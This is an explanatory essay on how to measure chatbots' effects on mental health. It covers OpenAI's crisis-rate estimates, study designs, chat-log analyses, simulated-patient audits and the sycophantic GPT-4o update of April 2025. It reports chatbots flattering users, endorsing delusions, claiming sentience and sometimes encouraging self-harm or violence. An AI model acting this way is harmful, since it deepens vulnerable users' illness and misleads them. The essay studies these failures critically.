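| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

About 53% of the flags are false, even though the system wrongly flags only one in a thousand users who aren't in crisis. It flags 0.19% of users, nearly twice the share who are actually in crisis.

Someone who knows both error rates can correct for this. The true share is (F + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1), where F is the share flagged, Se is the sensitivity and Sp is the specificity. In the example, that is 0.0009/0.899, which matches the true share of 0.1%. The next table applies the formula to OpenAI's figures, assuming that they are uncorrected and that sensitivity is 90%.

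| Assumed specificity | True share if the system flags 0.07% | True share if the system flags 0.15% |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | Impossible | 0.056% |
| 99.95% | 0.022% | 0.111% |
| 99.99% | 0.067% | 0.156% |
| 100% | 0.078% | 0.167% |

With a specificity of 99.9%, the system would flag about 0.1% of users even if nobody was psychotic or manic. That is more than the 0.07% OpenAI reported, so if 0.07% is an uncorrected count, the specificity must be at least 99.93%. The true share of users with psychosis or mania would be three times as high with a specificity of 99.99% as with 99.95%.

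False alarms may also be more common among heavy users. Suppose the system checks each message separately and wrongly flags one in 100,000. A person who sends 20 messages a week has a 0.02% chance of a false flag that week, and a person who sends 500 has a 0.5% chance. The heavy user would look 25 times as likely to be in crisis even if neither was. Heavy users also have more chances to mention distress that a light user may feel but never type. A study that compared OpenAI's flags with hours of use could find a strong association for these reasons alone.

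OpenAI could measure its false alarms with fairly little work. If clinicians read 1,000 flagged conversations chosen at random, they could estimate the share of false flags to within about three percentage points. Missed cases are much harder to measure. In the example, only 100 of the 998,101 unflagged users are in crisis, so clinicians would have to read about 10,000 people's conversations to find one missed case.

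### What a weekly share includes

Even if the 0.15% estimate is exactly right, it includes both people who were suicidal before they used ChatGPT and any whom ChatGPT made suicidal. It doesn't show how many people are in each group.

The share of people in crisis at one time, or prevalence, depends on how many enter a crisis and how long each crisis lasts. ChatGPT could therefore raise prevalence by prolonging existing crises, without causing new ones. In a hypothetical example, if 100 in every million users enter a crisis each week and each crisis lasts 10 weeks, 0.1% of users will be in crisis in any week. If ChatGPT prolonged each crisis to 15 weeks, the share would rise to 0.15%.

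The share also depends on what people are willing to tell a chatbot. If a new model answered every mention of suicide with only a hotline number, some users would stop mentioning it, and the share would fall without anyone feeling better. A more sympathetic model could raise the share by getting people to admit what they had kept to themselves. Users who die, go into hospital or switch to another chatbot drop out of the count. Platformer hoped that new figures within a year would show whether OpenAI's changes had made these harms less common, but a lower share alone would not show that.

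### Matching the figures to a survey

The gap between OpenAI's 0.15% and the 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 who had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024 doesn't show that ChatGPT's users are unusually well. The 12.6% is a survey figure for a whole year, while OpenAI's figure covers a week and users of all ages around the world. Having serious thoughts of suicide is also much more common than planning it.

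Converting the weekly share to a yearly one requires knowing how often the same people appear. If the same 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15%. If they were different people each week, it would be 52 times as high, or 7.8%.

Matching the definitions improves the comparison but still doesn't show whether ChatGPT users have more suicidal crises than other people, fewer, or the same number. American surveys find that between 1% and 2% of adults make a suicide plan in a year. If the rate is 1.5% and those people are planning suicide in an average of five weeks of the year, about 0.14% of adults are doing so in any one week, which is close to OpenAI's figure. An average of two weeks would give 0.06%, and twenty weeks would give 0.58%. Only some of these people would tell ChatGPT, and nobody knows how many.

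The 0.07% figure for psychosis is also hard to interpret. About one person in 300 has schizophrenia, which is more than four times that rate. But many people with schizophrenia have few symptoms in a given week, and others would never describe them to a chatbot.

A better survey would compare how many ChatGPT users and non-users of the same ages in the same countries had planned suicide in the past seven days. Like the earlier surveys, though, it would not show whether the ChatGPT use or the suicide planning came first.

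### Does Vanderbilt's rate "converge"?

Bergson and colleagues wrote that their rate of AI psychosis at Vanderbilt, 0.013%, "converges with" OpenAI's 0.07%.

| | Vanderbilt | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People in the denominator | 215,712 who received mental health care | Everyone who used ChatGPT in a given week |
| Period | About 40 months | One week |
| Reason for counting someone | Clinical notes suggesting that a chatbot had worsened a diagnosed psychosis | Messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause |

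OpenAI's weekly figure is five times Vanderbilt's rate, and putting both on a 40-month timescale widens the gap. Suppose that signs of psychosis or mania last eight weeks on average, and that the same people keep using ChatGPT. Over 40 months, or about 174 weeks, the group with signs would be replaced about 22 times, so roughly 1.5% of users would show signs at some point. That is more than 100 times Vanderbilt's rate, although one would expect more psychosis among psychiatric patients than among the general public.

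OpenAI and Vanderbilt counted different things, so the gap between their rates doesn't mean that Vanderbilt missed 99% of its cases, and even identical rates would have been a coincidence. OpenAI counts a man with long-standing schizophrenia who asks ChatGPT about the people following him, even if its reply has no effect on him. Vanderbilt's raters would count him only if his notes suggested that a chatbot had made him worse.

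### Teenagers' minutes and missing alerts

In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which it applies automatically to accounts it identifies as belonging to someone under 18. It published early results on 7 October in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break.

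Average use can be low even when a few people use ChatGPT very heavily. If two teenagers in every hundred used it for three hours a day and the other 98 used it for 11 minutes, the average would be 14.4 minutes. The two heavy users matter most here, and the average does not show whether they were unwell before they started.

OpenAI also reported that nearly half of teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes, and presented this as a sign that its measures work, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters reporting. But teenagers who have chatted long enough to see a reminder may be about to stop anyway. To measure the reminder's effect, OpenAI could show it to a random half of the teenagers due to get one and compare how many in each group stop within five minutes.

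Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's systems miss teenagers in distress. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes tests on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no alert reached the parent. OpenAI objected that linking can take several hours and that most of the tests may have ended before the alerts were active. According to 凤凰网, Common Sense Media, the charity behind the tests, replied that it had linked some accounts for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

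If OpenAI's estimates rely on similar detection, they may leave out people who mention suicide only once. But a false alert to a parent can do harm, so the company may well require stronger evidence to send an alert than to count a user.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the tiny group at OpenAI that reads these conversations, which searches through millions of messages and can't keep up. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that one of the first signs of trouble was a wave of strange emails to Sam Altman and other executives in March 2025. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation, not signs of delusion.

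OpenAI could still count the cases from that period by running its newer tools on stored conversations. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler did something similar for one user, Allan Brooks, who came to believe in May 2025 that the fate of the world was in his hands. With Brooks's permission, Adler analysed more than a million words of his conversation with ChatGPT and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages (*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, 2025). With tools that judge the chatbot's side of a conversation, researchers could count how many users had delusions and how many of them the chatbot encouraged in those delusions.

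### Comparing people with themselves

ChatGPT's logs record when someone sent each message, and OpenAI can tell which version of the model answered. Few psychiatric studies have data this detailed. A researcher with access to it could check whether the tone of the replies changed when the model did.

One way to use such data is the case-crossover design, which the epidemiologist Malcolm Maclure introduced in 1991. It compares what a person was doing just before a sudden event with what they were doing at an earlier time. Donald Redelmeier and Robert Tibshirani used it in 1997 to study 699 drivers with mobile phones who had been in a collision. They checked the drivers' phone bills for calls in the ten minutes before each collision and in the same ten minutes on earlier days. After allowing for people who hadn't been driving on the earlier day, they estimated that the risk of a collision was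 about four times as high during or shortly after a call.

A hypothetical chatbot study includes 400 ChatGPT users who went to hospital after a suicide attempt. Researchers check whether each person used ChatGPT heavily in the week before the attempt and in a week one month earlier.

| | Heavy use a month earlier | No heavy use a month earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use in the week before the attempt | 60 | 70 |
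| No heavy use in the week before the attempt | 30 | 240 |

The 300 people whose use was the same in both weeks don't affect the result. Of the other 100, 70 used ChatGPT heavily only in the week before the attempt and 30 only in the earlier week, so the odds ratio is 70/30, or 2.3. If heavy use had no effect and nothing else had changed, those two groups should be about equal in size. If the association is causal, the attributable fraction among people who were using ChatGPT heavily before the attempt is 1.3/2.3, or 57%.

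The design removes confounding by anything that stays the same for a month. A person's genes, childhood and old diagnoses are the same in both weeks, so they can't explain why use was higher in one of them. This is a great advantage because much vulnerability is never recorded, and researchers can control for stable vulnerabilities without knowing about them.

The design doesn't remove confounding when a person's condition worsens. Suppose 40 of the 70 people stopped sleeping in the final week, and the insomnia both made them suicidal and led them to use ChatGPT at night. Without the insomnia, they would not have used it heavily in either week, so the comparison would be 30 against 30 and the ratio would be 1. The ratio of 2.3 could therefore come entirely from a deterioration that ChatGPT didn't cause.

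Researchers could check for this by looking at whether use of a search engine or a games app rose just as much before the attempt. If it did, the likely explanation would be that the person was awake all night. Comparing long personal conversations with long sessions of homework or programming could also help, though people in distress might prefer to talk. Researchers would also need data on users who had no crisis, because use would rise among everyone if ChatGPT was becoming more popular that month. To correct for that, they should divide the ratio for people who made an attempt by the ratio for the rest.

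The design is also less suited to slow harm, because it works best when the exposure is brief and the event is sudden, as with a phone call and a car crash. Someone who talks to a chatbot for four hours a night from January to June and becomes psychotic in June is a heavy user in both of the weeks being compared, and so contributes nothing to the estimate. Researchers could choose an earlier comparison week, but a longer gap allows more time for the person's health to change for other reasons. The onset of psychosis is also harder to date than a suicide attempt.

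The design can still help identify who is most at risk. Researchers could calculate separate ratios for people with and without an earlier diagnosis. To turn those ratios into numbers of extra cases, they would need to know how many users are in each group and how often they come to harm.

### Linking chats to medical records

OpenAI rarely learns what happens to its users. When someone who has been writing about suicide stops writing, they may have recovered, gone into hospital, died or started using another chatbot. Hospitals know about many of these outcomes but usually know nothing about the conversations.

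NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A study of her medical records alone would have missed the months when she was most at risk, while one limited to her chats would not have recorded her death.

Linkage joins the two kinds of record for the same person. Usually a trusted third party matches names and dates of birth, replaces them with a code, and gives researchers the joined records. Linkage would be easiest in a country such as Denmark, where everyone has a national identity number and national registers record hospital stays and deaths. In the United States, a person's records may be spread across several hospitals and insurers.

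Linkage matters partly because suicide is rare. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If half the linked users were heavy users and their risk was 50% higher than that of light users, researchers would need about 190 suicides for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That means following roughly two million users for a year. To detect a 5% difference, they would need about 13,000 suicides and nearly 150 million users. Only a study using a large company's records could approach that size, and it would still need to deal with confounding.

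Asking users for consent to study their records respects their privacy, but it can distort the results. In a hypothetical study, 20 of 1,000 heavy users have a crisis, compared with 10 of 1,000 light users, so the true risk ratio is 2. Only 30% of the heavy users who had a crisis agree to share their records, because they are ashamed or distrust the company, while 60% of everyone else agrees. The researchers would see 6 crises among 594 heavy users and 6 among 600 light users, a ratio of almost exactly 1. People with delusions about ChatGPT might be especially unwilling to share their records, and researchers can't ask users who have died.

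Using everyone's records without consent would avoid this bias, and researchers in some countries may do so with medical registers under strict rules. But conversations with a chatbot can contain far more intimate detail than a list of diagnoses, and they often include other people's secrets. As a compromise, OpenAI could calculate a few numbers for each user, such as hours of personal conversation after midnight and how many delusional statements the chatbot endorsed, and link only those. Outsiders would need to check the calculation on volunteers' conversations, but nobody outside the company would read other users' messages.

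OpenAI's privacy plans could make such research harder. In a post about its dispute with *The New York Times* over users' conversations, OpenAI describes plans to encrypt messages so that not even the company can read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious risks, such as a threat to someone's life, might reach a small team of human reviewers. Encryption would protect people who confide in ChatGPT, but depending on how OpenAI built it, it could also prevent anyone from rereading old conversations with better tools or checking a random sample for missed cases.

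OpenAI currently decides which figures to publish, when, and with how much detail about the method. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) blames the companies' deliberate secrecy for much of what the public doesn't know. The largest collection of such chat logs outside a company belongs to the Human Line Project, which had almost 450 stories by June 2026, all submitted voluntarily.

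Governments can demand more data than OpenAI publishes. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several American states have subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation into users' safety. Such an investigation may uncover unpublished internal estimates, but its purpose is to find out whether the company broke the law. An independent body that held the linked data and approved studies with plans published in advance would be better for research. This would prevent OpenAI from withholding results it disliked, and researchers from searching through the data until they found an alarming one.

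### What California will make companies report

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect at the start of 2026. According to Mills Rodrigo, it requires companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, guard against harmful content, remind young users every three hours to take a break, and report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

The law, as the legislature passed it in 2025, requires companies to report annually starting in July 2027. Each company must state how many times it referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. It must also describe its procedures for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts, and for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicide in harmful ways. The office will publish the data on its website.

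The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. One user can account for many of them, as Adam Raine did, according to OpenAI. A company's total could double because its chatbot became more cautious, because it gained users, or because it failed to help the users it had. The law doesn't require companies to report how many different people they referred, how many users they have, what happened to anyone afterwards, or anything about psychosis.

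The office also cannot request more, because the law limits the annual report to the listed items and bars personal information about users. If legislators added the number of different people referred and the number of active users to that list, both broken down by age group and model version, the office could at least calculate a rate and see whether it changed when a company released a new model. These figures would not identify anyone, and OpenAI has already published a rate of this kind for a single period, which it did not name.

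## Chat logs and simulated patients

OpenAI publishes counts of troubled conversations but not the conversations. Outside researchers who want to read what a chatbot wrote to someone with delusions usually have to ask that person for the log. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, one of whom died by suicide. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, some came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred others whose stories they had investigated. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

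The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes for things that users or chatbots did, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be conscious. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then processed every message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fit the message. On a test set of 560 messages, it matched the majority view of three human raters 77.9% of the time. Kappa was 0.57, close to the agreement among the human raters. Agreement was much worse for some codes, with a kappa of 0.08 for whether the chatbot had overstated its abilities. The rates are therefore approximate.

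More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. In 37.5% of the messages, the chatbot described the user or the user's ideas as hugely significant, telling one person that their insight was the kind that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP". In 21.2%, it implied that it was sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages.

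Two researchers checked the most sensitive messages by hand and confirmed 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. It responded worse to the 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging it in 16.7% of cases and encouraging it in 33.3%, though one passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement.

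These figures show what the chatbots wrote to people who became delusional, but not whether it differed from what they wrote to anyone else. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions and had none from people who stayed well. GPT-4o might have flattered contented users just as often. The logs also came without diagnoses or medical outcomes, so nobody can tell which of the 19 were already vulnerable. Jared Moore, who led the study, told Futurism that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in," delusional spirals (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*). The logs are better evidence that chatbots play a role in these spirals than that they encourage them.

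### Who moves whom

A chatbot that repeats a user's delusions may be influencing the user or only following the user's lead. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two using logs from 19 people, drawn from largely the same collection. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, and the users in 15.3% of theirs.

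The researchers then modelled how each delusional message changed the chance of another. For a user's message, the model is

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = a + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂

where a is the user's baseline, z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is that of the user's own. Every delusional message adds to one of these totals, and the addition then fades by a fixed proportion with each further message the user writes. The b terms are the strength of each influence. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

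| Influence | Strength (b) | Messages until half has faded | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The first and last columns of numbers are in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Users' influence on the chatbot was strong but brief, falling from 5.68 to about 1.3 after one more chatbot message and 0.3 after two. The chatbot's influence on users started much weaker but faded more slowly, so it was the larger of the two by the third message.

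The largest influence, on average, was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. In about a quarter of its messages, its earlier endorsements had raised the odds of another more than sevenfold. A user could therefore start a delusional conversation that the chatbot kept going. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing both whether a chatbot avoids bad replies and whether it can recover after giving one.

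The statistical model fitted the data significantly worse without the chatbot's influence on the user, which is evidence that the chatbots did more than echo their users. But with 390,447 messages, even a slight influence would be statistically significant, and the full model improved the fit (the log-likelihood) by only about 1%.

### From the next message to an illness

The model tests whether the chatbot's messages help predict the user's next messages better than the user's own earlier messages do alone. Economists call this Granger causality. Mehta and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient for causal influence, because it doesn't rule out confounding.

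Suppose a man is becoming manic. At midnight he hints at a discovery, and the chatbot tells him it will change physics. By one o'clock he is writing that he has been chosen. The chatbot's reply predicts his later message, but his mania was getting worse anyway and might have led him to write the same thing after a less enthusiastic reply. The model adjusts for delusions he has already typed, but not for a worsening state he hasn't yet put into words.

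Even if the reply caused his next message, it might not have made him more ill. The labels record what people wrote, and the researchers warn that the labels don't measure conviction, distress or clinical state. An encouraging reply might lead him to express a belief he already held, while a sceptical one might lead him to hide it. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, points out that people in very different mental states can write similar things, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least.

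The timescales also differ greatly. Half of the chatbot's influence on the user faded within a single message, although the effects of repeated endorsements could build up. A psychotic episode lasts for days or months. To connect the chatbot's influence to such episodes, researchers would need to know whether people who received more endorsements slept less, held their beliefs more firmly or went into hospital more often. All 19 people had already had delusions, so these logs can't show how the risk of becoming delusional varies with the chatbot's replies.

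### An audit with simulated patients

Researchers can't ethically assign a person with psychosis to a chatbot that agrees with everything, but they can have a language model play the patient. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, did this in an audit published in *Nature Medicine*. They gave their simulated users one of five vulnerabilities and one of six aims:

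| Vulnerability | Aim in the conversation |
|---|---|
| Depression | Have a belief confirmed |
| Psychosis | Get permission or help for a risky action |
| Mania | Get reassurance that allows avoidance |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Become dependent on the chatbot |
| Insecure attachment (fear of abandonment) | Play down symptoms |
| | Glorify suffering or an extreme state |

Pairing every vulnerability with every aim gave 30 kinds of user. Each talked three times to each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. The chatbots were two versions each of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and one of Llama. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to behave realistically while trying to provoke an unsafe reply. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for "concerning behavior" and on 12 other measures, such as encouraging dependence.

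Scores, where lower is better, were worst for users with psychosis and mania and best for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. They generally rose as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. One Claude model had played the patients and another had done the scoring, so the researchers repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, which was still better than the 3.02 of the next best chatbot in the original audit.

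To check the automated scores, 27 doctors rated 375 exchanges without knowing which chatbot had written the replies. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the automated scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between two doctors rating the same exchanges was only 0.41. The automated scores are therefore about as good as one doctor's opinion, but doctors often disagree about which replies are concerning. Ten of the 27 doctors gave a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. The doctors rated 80% of the simulated users' messages as plausible or genuine. Microsoft AI paid for the doctors' ratings. It employs the senior researcher and makes a chatbot that was not in the audit.

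Doctors' disagreement is understandable, because some behaviour that lowers a chatbot's score can also be good care. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one of the journal's reviewers pointed out that therapists for psychosis routinely validate a patient's feelings and present unusual experiences as normal. It becomes a problem when a chatbot also validates a delusional belief. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a similar simulated test, scores empathy separately from whether a reply confirms a delusion.

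### Half of a loop

Weilnhammer and colleagues think chatbots and vulnerable users form a loop, in which supportive replies strengthen the habits of thought that keep the user ill. A reviewer objected that the first version of their paper did not show a loop, since a chatbot that got worse regardless of what the user said would produce the same results.

The researchers responded with an experiment that would be hard to run on people. They found the first reply in a conversation that scored 7 or more, replaced it with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next five replies were on average 0.4 to 0.7 points less concerning than those in an unaltered copy of the conversation. In another test, they toned down the user message that came just before the bad reply, and the chatbot's reply improved considerably.

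These experiments confirm that a bad reply makes later ones worse, as Mehta and colleagues inferred from real logs. But they are weak evidence of how the chatbot's replies affect users. When the chatbot wrote a safer reply, the simulated users pushed only slightly less hard towards their aims. This is difficult to interpret because, as the researchers explain, they had instructed the simulated users to keep pushing. A real person might have calmed down or switched to a more agreeable chatbot.

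### A bigger dose or a bigger effect?

Weilnhammer and colleagues also simulated mentally healthy adults with the same six aims. Each chatbot had 18 conversations with these users and 90 with the vulnerable ones. Scores for concerning behaviour were significantly lower with the healthy users, and the researchers conclude that the risks are specific to vulnerable users.

One possible reason for the gap is that chatbots become more compliant when a user seems distressed. Another is that they are equally compliant with everyone, but agreeing with a worse plan results in a worse reply. A chatbot that approves of every plan will approve of a healthy man's week off work and a manic man's decision to spend his savings, and only the second approval is dangerous advice.

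In either case, the groups differ in their exposure, whereas effect modification, as used so far, means that the same exposure has different effects. The audit measured the chatbot's text, and no one in it could become ill. Suppose inspectors found that a pharmacy was giving double doses to patients with weak kidneys. They would have good reason to intervene, but they could not tell from the prescriptions alone how many patients had been poisoned, or whether a given dose did more damage to weak kidneys than to healthy ones.

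Worse replies to vulnerable people could count as effect modification in a later study, depending on how researchers defined the exposure. If they compared hours of use, worse replies could partly explain why an hour did more harm to a vulnerable person. If they compared people who had received the same harmful reply, worse replies could not explain the difference, and any that remained would come from the people themselves.

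### Replaying cases that went wrong

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) built their tests from 18 cases of harm described in news reports and lawsuits, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 turned them into 2,160 scenarios by varying the user's age, gender, income and circumstances. It also wrote the user's messages, which became more disturbed as the conversation went on. Four models replied, producing 157,054 exchanges.

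GPT-5-mini then rated whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. Excluding the opening small talk, it rated 53% of replies as improving the situation, 10% as neutral and 37% as worsening it. Ratings varied widely by model, from about 87% of replies rated as improvements for GPT-5 to 26% for Euryale, a model popular for role-play.

"Worsens" is a rating that GPT-5-mini gave to replies. The replies couldn't affect the simulated users' conditions, because the researchers had written all the users' messages in advance. Even a user who received excellent advice at the start still deteriorated as scripted. GPT-5-mini also read a description of the scenario, including its bad outcome, before rating each reply, which may have made it harsher than a rater who didn't know the outcome.

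The most useful result for studying pre-existing vulnerability is that GPT-5's share of helpful replies rose from 76% at the first signs of trouble to 93% in the fourth stage, when the crisis was far more obvious. If real conversations follow the same pattern, chatbots are least reliable with people whose illness is only emerging, who are also the most likely to be undiagnosed.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead of invented ones. The researchers gave 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 users to newer models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1, and scored each model's next reply. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 86.2% in the original conversations.

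Most of that drop may not be due to better models. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but when the researchers gave it the same excerpts, its rate was only 50.3%. They had chosen the excerpts because the original replies were bad, so a second attempt by the same model would tend to look better. The original chatbots may also have had instructions or memories of earlier conversations that the test left out. It is fairer to compare 15.6% with 50.3%, and the improvement is still large.

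Larger or newer models did not always do better than their predecessors, and one version of Grok 4.20 had a rate of about 70%. Longer conversations also made some behaviour worse. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% once the researchers added 350 earlier messages. The ten exchanges in the *Nature Medicine* audit may therefore be too few to show how a chatbot behaves after weeks of conversation.

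### The chain from a reply to a harm

Three links connect a chatbot's replies to the number of people harmed. The first is the chance that it gives a harmful reply when a risky subject comes up. The second is how often vulnerable people have such conversations. The third is how much each harmful reply changes a person's risk of psychosis, self-harm or suicide. If the effects are small and simply add up, then

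extra cases = people × risky conversations per person × chance of a harmful reply × added risk per harmful reply

In the worked example at the start, 40 of the 2,000 vulnerable heavy users would have come to harm without the assistant. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the 2,000 has 50 risky conversations a year and the assistant gives a harmful reply in 20% of them, for a total of 20,000 harmful replies. The table keeps these numbers fixed and changes only how often harmful replies lead to harm.

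| Risk added by one harmful reply | Extra cases | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 33% |
| 1 in 200 | 100 | 71% |

Even if an audit measured the 20% perfectly, the assistant's share of the harm could be anywhere from nothing to most of it. The assistant might even reduce harm overall, because the other 80,000 replies may do some good. If each of those lowered the risk by 1 in 8,000, they would prevent 10 cases. In the second row, the assistant would then have prevented nine more cases than its 20,000 harmful replies caused.

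The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Suppose an audit found harmful replies in 20% of risky conversations with vulnerable users and 5% of those with healthy users. If a harmful reply had the same effect on everyone, each risky conversation would add four times as much risk for a vulnerable user as for a healthy one. If a harmful reply were ten times as dangerous to vulnerable users, each conversation would add 40 times as much. If harmful replies had no effect on anyone, the difference in rates would cause no difference in harm.

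The first two links are also uncertain. The simulated users in the *Nature Medicine* audit were trying to provoke bad replies, and the University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warns against treating the results as estimates of how often concerning conversations happen in ordinary use. OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in crisis each week are the best public evidence on the second link, but they don't show how many of those users received a harmful reply.

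Nobody has measured the third link. Morrin proposes asking people after a short conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence, and how strongly they want to continue, then checking how they sleep that night. Measuring changes in certainty or sleep would not show illness, but it would come closer than scoring the chatbot's text. He also wants patients to donate transcripts that researchers can link to their health records.

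### Why test chatbots this way at all

The formula also provides the best argument for these tests. If a company halves the chance of a harmful reply and nothing else changes, it halves the number of extra cases, whether there were 100 or 20. Reducing the first link is therefore worthwhile even if the size of the last is unknown. Car makers use crash tests for a similar reason, although the tests can't show how many drivers will die next year.

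Making a chatbot more cautious might drive some users to a less cautious one, and making it warmer might keep them talking for longer. Harm might also depend on a long run of bad replies, in which case halving the number of bad replies could prevent far more than half of the harm.

Simulated tests put no patient at risk, and a company can run them before it releases a model. A model may no longer exist by the time epidemiologists have recruited patients and followed them for a year, but researchers can repeat an audit on its replacement within days. An audit can also show which users and subjects a chatbot handles badly, so its makers know what to fix. In the *Nature Medicine* audit, newer versions generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Weilnhammer and colleagues have published their conversations and scores, so other researchers can check the ratings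 or apply their own.

Published tests lose value if companies train their models to pass them. Morrin makes this objection to fixed sets of questions, and simulated users who vary what they say only partly avoid the problem. To find out whether a better score means less harm, researchers would need to compare the scores of successive models with what happened to their users. If crises became more common among similar users whenever a company released a model with worse scores, that would be the first real evidence that the scores are related to harm.

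## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 as a natural experiment

In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally gave its users a worse model for a few days. On 24 April it began replacing GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with an updated version, and it finished the next day. By 27 April it had recognized that the new version was too agreeable. That night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

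OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives these dates and explains the mistake. The company had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's pre-launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it.

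OpenAI described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and admitted that sycophancy could "cause distress". Three days later it added that the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and that this raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects replies that users reported at the time. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

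### Why a sudden change is useful

In a natural experiment, something outside people's control changes their exposure, and researchers compare outcomes with and without the change. Confounding was a problem in the surveys and the Reddit study because lonely or unwell people choose to use chatbots more. But ChatGPT's users did not choose the April update, and their underlying risks, such as loneliness or a family history of schizophrenia, would have barely changed between Thursday and Friday. If crises among them had suddenly become more common that weekend, the update would be the likely cause.

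The rollback makes the case even more useful, because many things could cause a rise in harm in late April but few would also cause a fall four days later.

Researchers could also sort users by the diagnoses and symptoms they had before 24 April, then check whether crises rose more after the update among those who were already vulnerable. The update can't have affected those earlier diagnoses or symptoms, so this would avoid the problem of symptoms that are both cause and effect.

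However, the comparison is between a very sycophantic GPT-4o and a less sycophantic one. Georgetown Law notes that sycophancy was a problem across the industry both before the update and after the rollback. Whether or not a study found a jump in harm in April, it would not show how users would have fared with no chatbot, so finding no jump would not mean that GPT-4o was safe.

### Cases that cluster in 2025

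Some of the best-known cases happened outside those few days. OpenAI's executives were already receiving strange emails from users in March, and Adam Raine died two weeks before the update. In May, after the rollback, Allan Brooks came to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. If ChatGPT contributed to these cases, the ordinary versions of GPT-4o must have been able to do so.

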